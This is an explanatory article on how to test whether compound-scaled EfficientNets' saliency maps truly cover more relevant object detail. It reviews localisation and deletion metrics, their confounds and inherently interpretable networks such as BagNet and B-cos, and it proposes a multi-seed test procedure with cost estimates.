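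Averages over many images may be much steadier across training runs than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that heatmaps vary with the random seed, but reports that correlations between the scores of image regions stayed stable across seeds for ResNet-50 and Inception V3.

Dollár and colleagues' repeated training runs showed that accuracy is also steady, so one run is often enough to compare accuracies that differ by 2 points. Maps are less steady. The two pneumonia networks had almost the same AUC, but their maps differed considerably.

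The evidence that maps become less faithful with depth also comes from only one pretrained network at each depth. Hesse and colleagues repeated the extra training of ResNet-50 with five random seeds and got almost identical scores, but all five versions started from the same pretrained weights. The depth result is still unlikely to be luck, because if depth made no difference, four networks would fall in this order only one time in 24, and the VGG networks showed the same decline. The width result is less secure because it compares only two networks. Almost all methods scored lower on the wider one, but they were all applied to the same pair, so a single unusual training run could have affected all their scores.

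## How could the claim about relevant object detail be tested?

Tan and Le claim that the compound model's maps cover "more relevant regions with more object details". Repeated training runs would show whether the differences between their maps are stable, but couldn't confirm this claim because Tan and Le don't say how to measure relevance or detail. The claim has at least four parts that researchers could measure separately.

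| Part of the claim | Possible measure | What else could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The heat falls on the objects | Share of the heat inside the objects' outlines | Size of the map grid |
| The map covers all the objects | Share of objects hotter than the photograph's average | A broad, diffuse map |
| The network uses fine detail | Fall in class score when the objects are blurred | Unfamiliarity with blurred objects |
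| The network relies on objects more than background | Falls in class score when patches of each are deleted | Reactions to blank patches |

The first two parts concern localisation and the last two concern reliance, so a network could do well on one pair and badly on the other.

### Does the heat fall on the object?

The simplest localisation score is the pointing game, which counts a hit if the hottest pixel of the map lies on the object. Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, show that this score doesn't measure how much of the heat is on the object. A map for "zebra" and a map for "person" both counted as hits, although 61.6% of the heat was on the zebra and only 14.7% on the person. Maps for a horse and a boat counted as misses because their hottest pixels fell just outside the outlines, even though more than half of the heat was inside.

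The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map. If $M(p)$ is the heat at pixel $p$ and $O$ is the set of pixels inside the object's outline, the score is

$$E=\frac{\sum_{p\in O}M(p)}{\sum_p M(p)}.$$

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues used both scores in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), a benchmark of 13 explanation methods on eight networks, one convolutional and seven based wholly or partly on transformers. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. For the ordinary pointing game, they counted a point anywhere in the rectangle around the object as a hit. These rectangles covered 59% of the photograph on average, and a randomly placed point scored 0.61.

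Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the networks. Its energy scores on the same three were 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60, so 40–49% of the heat was off the object. These energy scores are still far better than an even map's. An even map would score 0.18, the average share of the photograph inside the outlines.

The choice of photographs also matters. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on the ordinary pointing game in this benchmark but 0.38 in Raatikainen and Rahtu's experiments, which used exact outlines and everyday scenes from another dataset, COCO. Their energy-style score was 30.5% for all objects and 11.9% for objects that take up less than a tenth of the image. The 11.9% is hard to judge without knowing what an even map would score on the same objects.

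Nishankar and colleagues also ranked the methods on each network by the ordinary pointing game. The average correlation between rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order on every network. A method that locates objects well on one network may therefore do badly on another, and a difference between two networks' maps may reflect how well the method works on each. This is probably less of a problem for Tan and Le's comparison, because five EfficientNets have much more in common than these eight networks do. The correlation may be low partly because so many methods score near the maximum. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven scored at least 0.92, so small differences decided their order.

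The energy score has two further faults that matter for the EfficientNets. First, it favours finer grids. For example, suppose a square loaf is one fifth as wide as the photograph and each map has one hot cell centred on it. After bilinear enlargement, about 83% of the heat from a 7×7 grid lies inside the loaf, compared with all of the heat from a 10×10 or 14×14 grid. The compound and resolution models would therefore score higher on this photograph even if every network responded only to the loaf.

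Second, the energy score doesn't measure coverage. It can be 100% even if the map highlights only one of five loaves in a photograph. A simple coverage score would count how many of the five are hotter on the map than the photograph's average. This requires a separate outline for each object.

Measuring fineness from the map alone is even harder. Nishankar and colleagues calculated how concentrated each map was, but warned that this measure mixes up selectivity with the coarseness of the grid. A better approach is to change the detail in the photograph and see how the network responds.

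### Does the network rely on the highlighted pixels?

Deletion and insertion tests compare the map with the network's behaviour. In a deletion test, researchers remove the hottest pixels first, then the next hottest, and record the probability of the class after each step. If $x_s$ is the photograph after step $s$ of $n$, the score is roughly the average probability,

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}P_c(x_s).$$

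A low score on a deletion test is good, because it means the probability fell quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the hottest pixels first, so a high score is good. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, which makes it risky to compare their scores.

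One difficulty is that researchers have to replace the missing pixels with something. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen examined the effect of this choice on breast MRI scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026). Their vision transformer classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They deleted patches in four ways: making them black, making them white, filling them with the scan's darkest value, or leaving them out of the transformer's computation. The table shows deletion scores, so lower is better.

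| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the weights that a transformer uses to pass information between patches.)

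With black patches, none of the methods did clearly better than deleting patches at random. The black fill was outside the range of values in the scans, so the network may have reacted to the strange patches regardless of what they replaced. When the network left the patches out, Grad-CAM did much better than random deletion. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that methods look similar to random deletion under any fixed fill, but their results support this only for black. The changes at the top of the ranking are also uncertain, because the gaps between the two best methods are small compared with the confidence intervals. The study covers only one network, which was right on 57% of the test scans.

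Researchers can't leave patches out of an image they give to an EfficientNet, because a convolution needs a value at every position. The best available substitute is probably to train the network further on photographs with blank patches, as Hesse and colleagues did.

A second difficulty is comparing networks that differ in confidence. Suppose two networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, and both probabilities fall steadily to zero as the first half of the pixels is removed. The deletion scores are about 0.25 and 0.15. The less confident network gets the better score, although the maps predicted the two declines equally well. In an insertion test, the same network would get the worse score.

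*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) found this pattern when it compared ordinary networks with ones trained to withstand small malicious changes to the image. The robust networks consistently had better deletion scores, and the ordinary ones had better insertion scores. Confidence alone predicted much of the difference between networks, and the paper advises against using either score to compare networks whose confidence differs. That advice applies to Tan and Le's five models, because a more accurate network may also be more confident.

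Confidence doesn't explain every such difference. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared a small vision transformer with two families of convolutional network, using three training seeds and about 200 images for each. The transformer had the best scores on both deletion and insertion, whereas a simple difference in confidence would improve one score and worsen the other. But the transformer's maps came from Attention Rollout, which doesn't work on convolutional networks, so the explanation method changed along with the network.

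### Sharper maps can be less faithful

A more detailed map isn't necessarily a better account of the network. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs. Grad-CAM++ produced compact maps that closely followed the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps spread over the whole hand and a little beyond. Ahmed and Syfullah tested both methods on 200 photographs, replacing deleted pixels with a blurred version of the image.

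| Order of pixels | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Both methods beat the random order, but the blurrier Grad-CAM maps did better on both tests. Multiplying each photograph by its map lowered the network's confidence by 97% on average with Grad-CAM++ and 54% with Grad-CAM. This last comparison favours broad maps because they leave more of the photograph visible. Ahmed and Syfullah think the compact Grad-CAM++ maps did worse because they left out parts of the hand that the network used. Another possible reason is that a compact map is close to zero over most of the image, so it gives little guidance on how to order the pixels there.

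The study tested one small network on one task, but that is enough to show that people shouldn't take a map's sharpness as a sign of faithfulness. It also shows why a map on the right object may not explain accuracy. For five misclassified photographs, the researchers drew one map for the correct sign and one for the sign the network chose. All ten maps fell on the hand, so the network had found the relevant region and still confused one sign with another.

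### Why a few examples mislead

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, object to judging explanation methods on individual photographs because the result depends on which ones the reader sees. In their experiments, most methods behaved consistently on most images but very differently on the best and worst few per cent.

They therefore devised a way to view thousands of maps at once. They combined four photographs into a 2×2 grid and drew the map for the class of the top-left photograph. In a good map, the heat should fall in that quarter, so they scored each map by the share of its positive heat there. They sorted 2,000 maps by score, divided them at the 2nd, 5th, 50th, 95th and 98th percentiles, and averaged the maps in each group. This produced six pictures ranging from the method's best results to its worst. The averages remain readable because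 the target is always in the same place.

By this division, a tenth of the maps belong to the four small groups at the extremes. If someone picks two photographs at random, as Tan and Le did, the chance that at least one is from an extreme group is $1-0.9^2=19\%$. Random selection prevents cherry-picking, but two photographs are too few to show how a network usually behaves.

The grid also avoids the assumption that a network should use only what is inside an object's outline, because any background in the top left photograph counts as correct. But the other three photographs may still be relevant. If two photographs in the grid show different breeds of dog, features of one dog can raise the score for the other breed. Rao and colleagues dealt with this by processing the four photographs separately and giving each its own classifier.

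Their grid would need changes for EfficientNet, because its squeeze-and-excitation modules would let the photographs in the grid affect one another. A simpler option is to use ordinary photographs, shift and resize each map so the object always occupies the same frame, and sort and average the maps in the same way.

### A proposed test

Nobody appears to have run a test that separates the four parts of Tan and Le's claim. The following proposed procedure uses safeguards from the studies above.

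1. **Train each model five times.** Use the depth, width, resolution and compound models, with one training recipe and different random seeds. In the last 30 passes through the data, blank out random patches in some photographs and blur random patches in others.

2. **Choose the photographs before drawing any maps.** Select 2,000 at random from those that have outlined objects and that all 20 networks classify correctly. Include enough photographs with several separately outlined objects to measure coverage.

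3. **Fix the classes.** For each photograph, draw the map for the correct class and subtract the map for one wrong class, the one with the highest average probability across the 20 networks, so that any shared pattern cancels.

4. **Put the maps on the same grid.** Average every map down to 7×7 cells, weighting each cell of the 10×10 maps by how much it overlaps the larger one. Don't rescale maps to their own maximum, and set negative values to zero only after the averaging.

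5. **Score localisation.** Calculate the share of heat inside the outlines and the share of objects that the map covers. Give each cell credit for the fraction of its area that lies inside an outline. Report small objects separately.

6. **Delete patches.** Divide each photograph into 16 patches, so that a patch covers the same share of the scene at every resolution. Delete the patches that mostly contain the object, then restore them and delete the same number of background patches. Also delete the map's hottest patches and, as a control, several random sets of the same size.

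7. **Blur the objects.** Remove the same amount of detail, relative to the size of the photograph, for every network.

Step 6 needs a score that doesn't depend on how large a network's class scores are. Let $\Delta_{\text{object}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{background}}$ be the average falls in the correct class's lead over the chosen wrong class when someone deletes patches of object and of background. The network's reliance on the object is then

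$$R=\frac{\Delta_{\text{object}}}{\Delta_{\text{object}}+\Delta_{\text{background}}}.$$

If the falls are 6 and 2 for one network and 12 and 4 for another, both have an $R$ of 75%. Similarly, dividing the average fall from blurring by $\Delta_{\text{object}}$ gives the share of the object's effect that depends on fine detail.

Large patches are important for this test. Nishankar and colleagues also tried a standard faithfulness test that alters 224 of a photograph's 50,176 pixels at a time, and its scores didn't separate the 13 methods. The average scores were between −0.07 and 0.09, much smaller than the variation between photographs. The researchers repeated the alteration only 20 times per photograph, so more repetitions might separate the methods better.

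All the networks see the same photographs, so the comparison is paired, and an unusually hard photograph affects every network's average. To estimate uncertainty, researchers would resample the photographs, keeping all 20 results for each one together. They would also need to compare whole training runs. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. If the compound and depth methods don't differ, the probability that all five networks from one method beat all five from the other is 2/252, or 0.8%. With three runs per method, the probability would be 10%, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence.

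### Which results would support or refute the claim?

Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference matters, for example 3 percentage points on every measure. The claim would then be well supported if the compound model beat each of the other three by at least that much on heat inside the outlines, coverage, reliance on the object and use of fine detail. The map's hottest patches should also beat the random patches by a similar proportion in every model. Otherwise, the results might only mean that the compound model's maps are more faithful than the others.

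The claim would fail if the compound model's advantage disappeared on the common grid and its reliance on objects and detail was no higher. A statistically insignificant difference wouldn't be enough to refute it, because the uncertainty would have to be small enough to rule out a 3-point advantage.

The results could well be mixed. If the compound model's maps had more heat on the objects but its $R$ was no different, the maps would locate objects better without showing that the model relies on them more. If the compound model did better on fine detail than the depth and width models but not the resolution model, larger images would be a more likely reason than compound scaling.

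Even if this test fully supported the claim, it wouldn't show that object detail makes the compound model more accurate. The test uses photographs that every network classifies correctly, while the 2-point gain comes from photographs that the compound model gets right and the others get wrong. To test whether detail causes the gain, someone could shrink the training and test photographs to 224 pixels, enlarge them to the compound model's usual size, and retrain the model on them. If it kept its lead, detail beyond 224 pixels couldn't be the reason.

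The outlines also limit which photographs the test can include. Neither the bakeshop nor the maze in Tan and Le's figure is a single object in front of a background, and an outline of the maze might cover most of the picture. The test would therefore work best for classes such as dogs, boats and loaves, and wouldn't show whether the claim holds for whole scenes.

### What would it cost?

Training would account for nearly all the computation. The four enlarged models use about 40% as much computation as B4, so a pass through the data might take 8 minutes on Dollár and colleagues' hardware, though time doesn't scale exactly with computation. At 350 passes, each network would take nearly two days to train, and all 20 would take between five and six weeks. Many research groups could do this, but it is a lot of work for one figure in a paper.

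The measurements would take little time by comparison. Nishankar and colleagues needed 26.5 milliseconds for a Grad-CAM map, so 2,000 maps from each of 20 networks would take about 18 minutes. Running the networks on 20 altered versions of each photograph would take perhaps another half hour if the networks were about as fast as ResNet-50. Outlining objects by hand could take longer than either.

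A pilot with one network per method would take about eight days of training. It would show whether putting the maps on a common grid removes the visible difference, though not whether compound scaling is better in general. If the difference disappeared, there would be little reason to train the other 16 networks.

### Networks with exact maps

Another option is to change the networks so that their maps are easier to interpret. BagNet, for example, uses small image patches, which make some errors easy to spot. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge found that their BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera.

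With patches of 33×33 pixels, BagNet's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of photographs. It was slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 photographs per second compared with 570, because it shrinks the grid less. The fixed patch size is a greater problem for the EfficientNet question, because Tan and Le's explanation relies partly on wider receptive fields, which a BagNet can't have. Scaled BagNets could show whether wider networks or larger images change which small patches matter, but not whether Tan and Le's explanation holds for EfficientNets.

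B-cos networks keep their ordinary receptive fields. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace the usual weighted sum in each layer with

$$\hat w^{T}x\;\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^{B-1},$$

where $x$ is the input, $\hat w$ is a list of weights scaled to length 1 and $B$ is a constant, usually 2. The cosine measures how closely the input matches the pattern in the weights. For an input of (3, 4), weights of (0.6, 0.8) match perfectly and give 5. Weights of (1, 0) give an ordinary sum of 3, but the cosine is 0.6, so the output shrinks to 1.8. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that resemble the input.

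For any given photograph, each cosine is just a number, so the layer acts like an ordinary weighted sum. Multiplying the layers together gives a single set of weights $W_c(x)$ for the whole network, and the class score is

$$S_c=\sum_p W_{c,p}(x)\,x_p.$$

The map shows the terms of this sum, which add up exactly to the score at the level of pixels as well as cells. To keep the sum exact, the convolutional versions omit the constants that layers normally add.

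The loss of accuracy depends on the network's design. A B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9% on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the ordinary version, while ConvNeXt-Tiny lost 5.0 points. In a 3×3 version of the grid test, 90.2% of the positive heat in the B-cos ResNet-50's own maps fell in the right photograph. The figure was about 27% for Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50, and it would be 11% for a map with evenly spread heat.

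An exact sum still doesn't predict what happens when the photograph changes, because deleting a patch also changes the weights $W_c(x)$ for all the other pixels. This may be why the B-cos ResNet-50's maps did much worse than BagNet-33's in Hesse and colleagues' single-deletion test. Some B-cos networks also learned to draw positive evidence for every class from the edges of the image. Böhle and colleagues found that subtracting the average map of all classes removed this pattern, and they changed the training targets to discourage it. So patch deletion and difference maps would be useful even for networks with exact maps.

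In the B-cos experiments with ResNets, the share of heat in the right photograph rose from 86.9% with 18 layers to 91.8% with 101, then dipped to 91.3% with 152. Deeper B-cos networks may therefore locate the right photograph slightly better, though the paper doesn't report repeated training runs for these models. Enlarging a B-cos version of EfficientNet-B0 in each of Tan and Le's four ways would allow a similar comparison of compound scaling with the alternatives. The maps would be easier to interpret than those in the original figure, but the results might not apply to ordinary EfficientNets.
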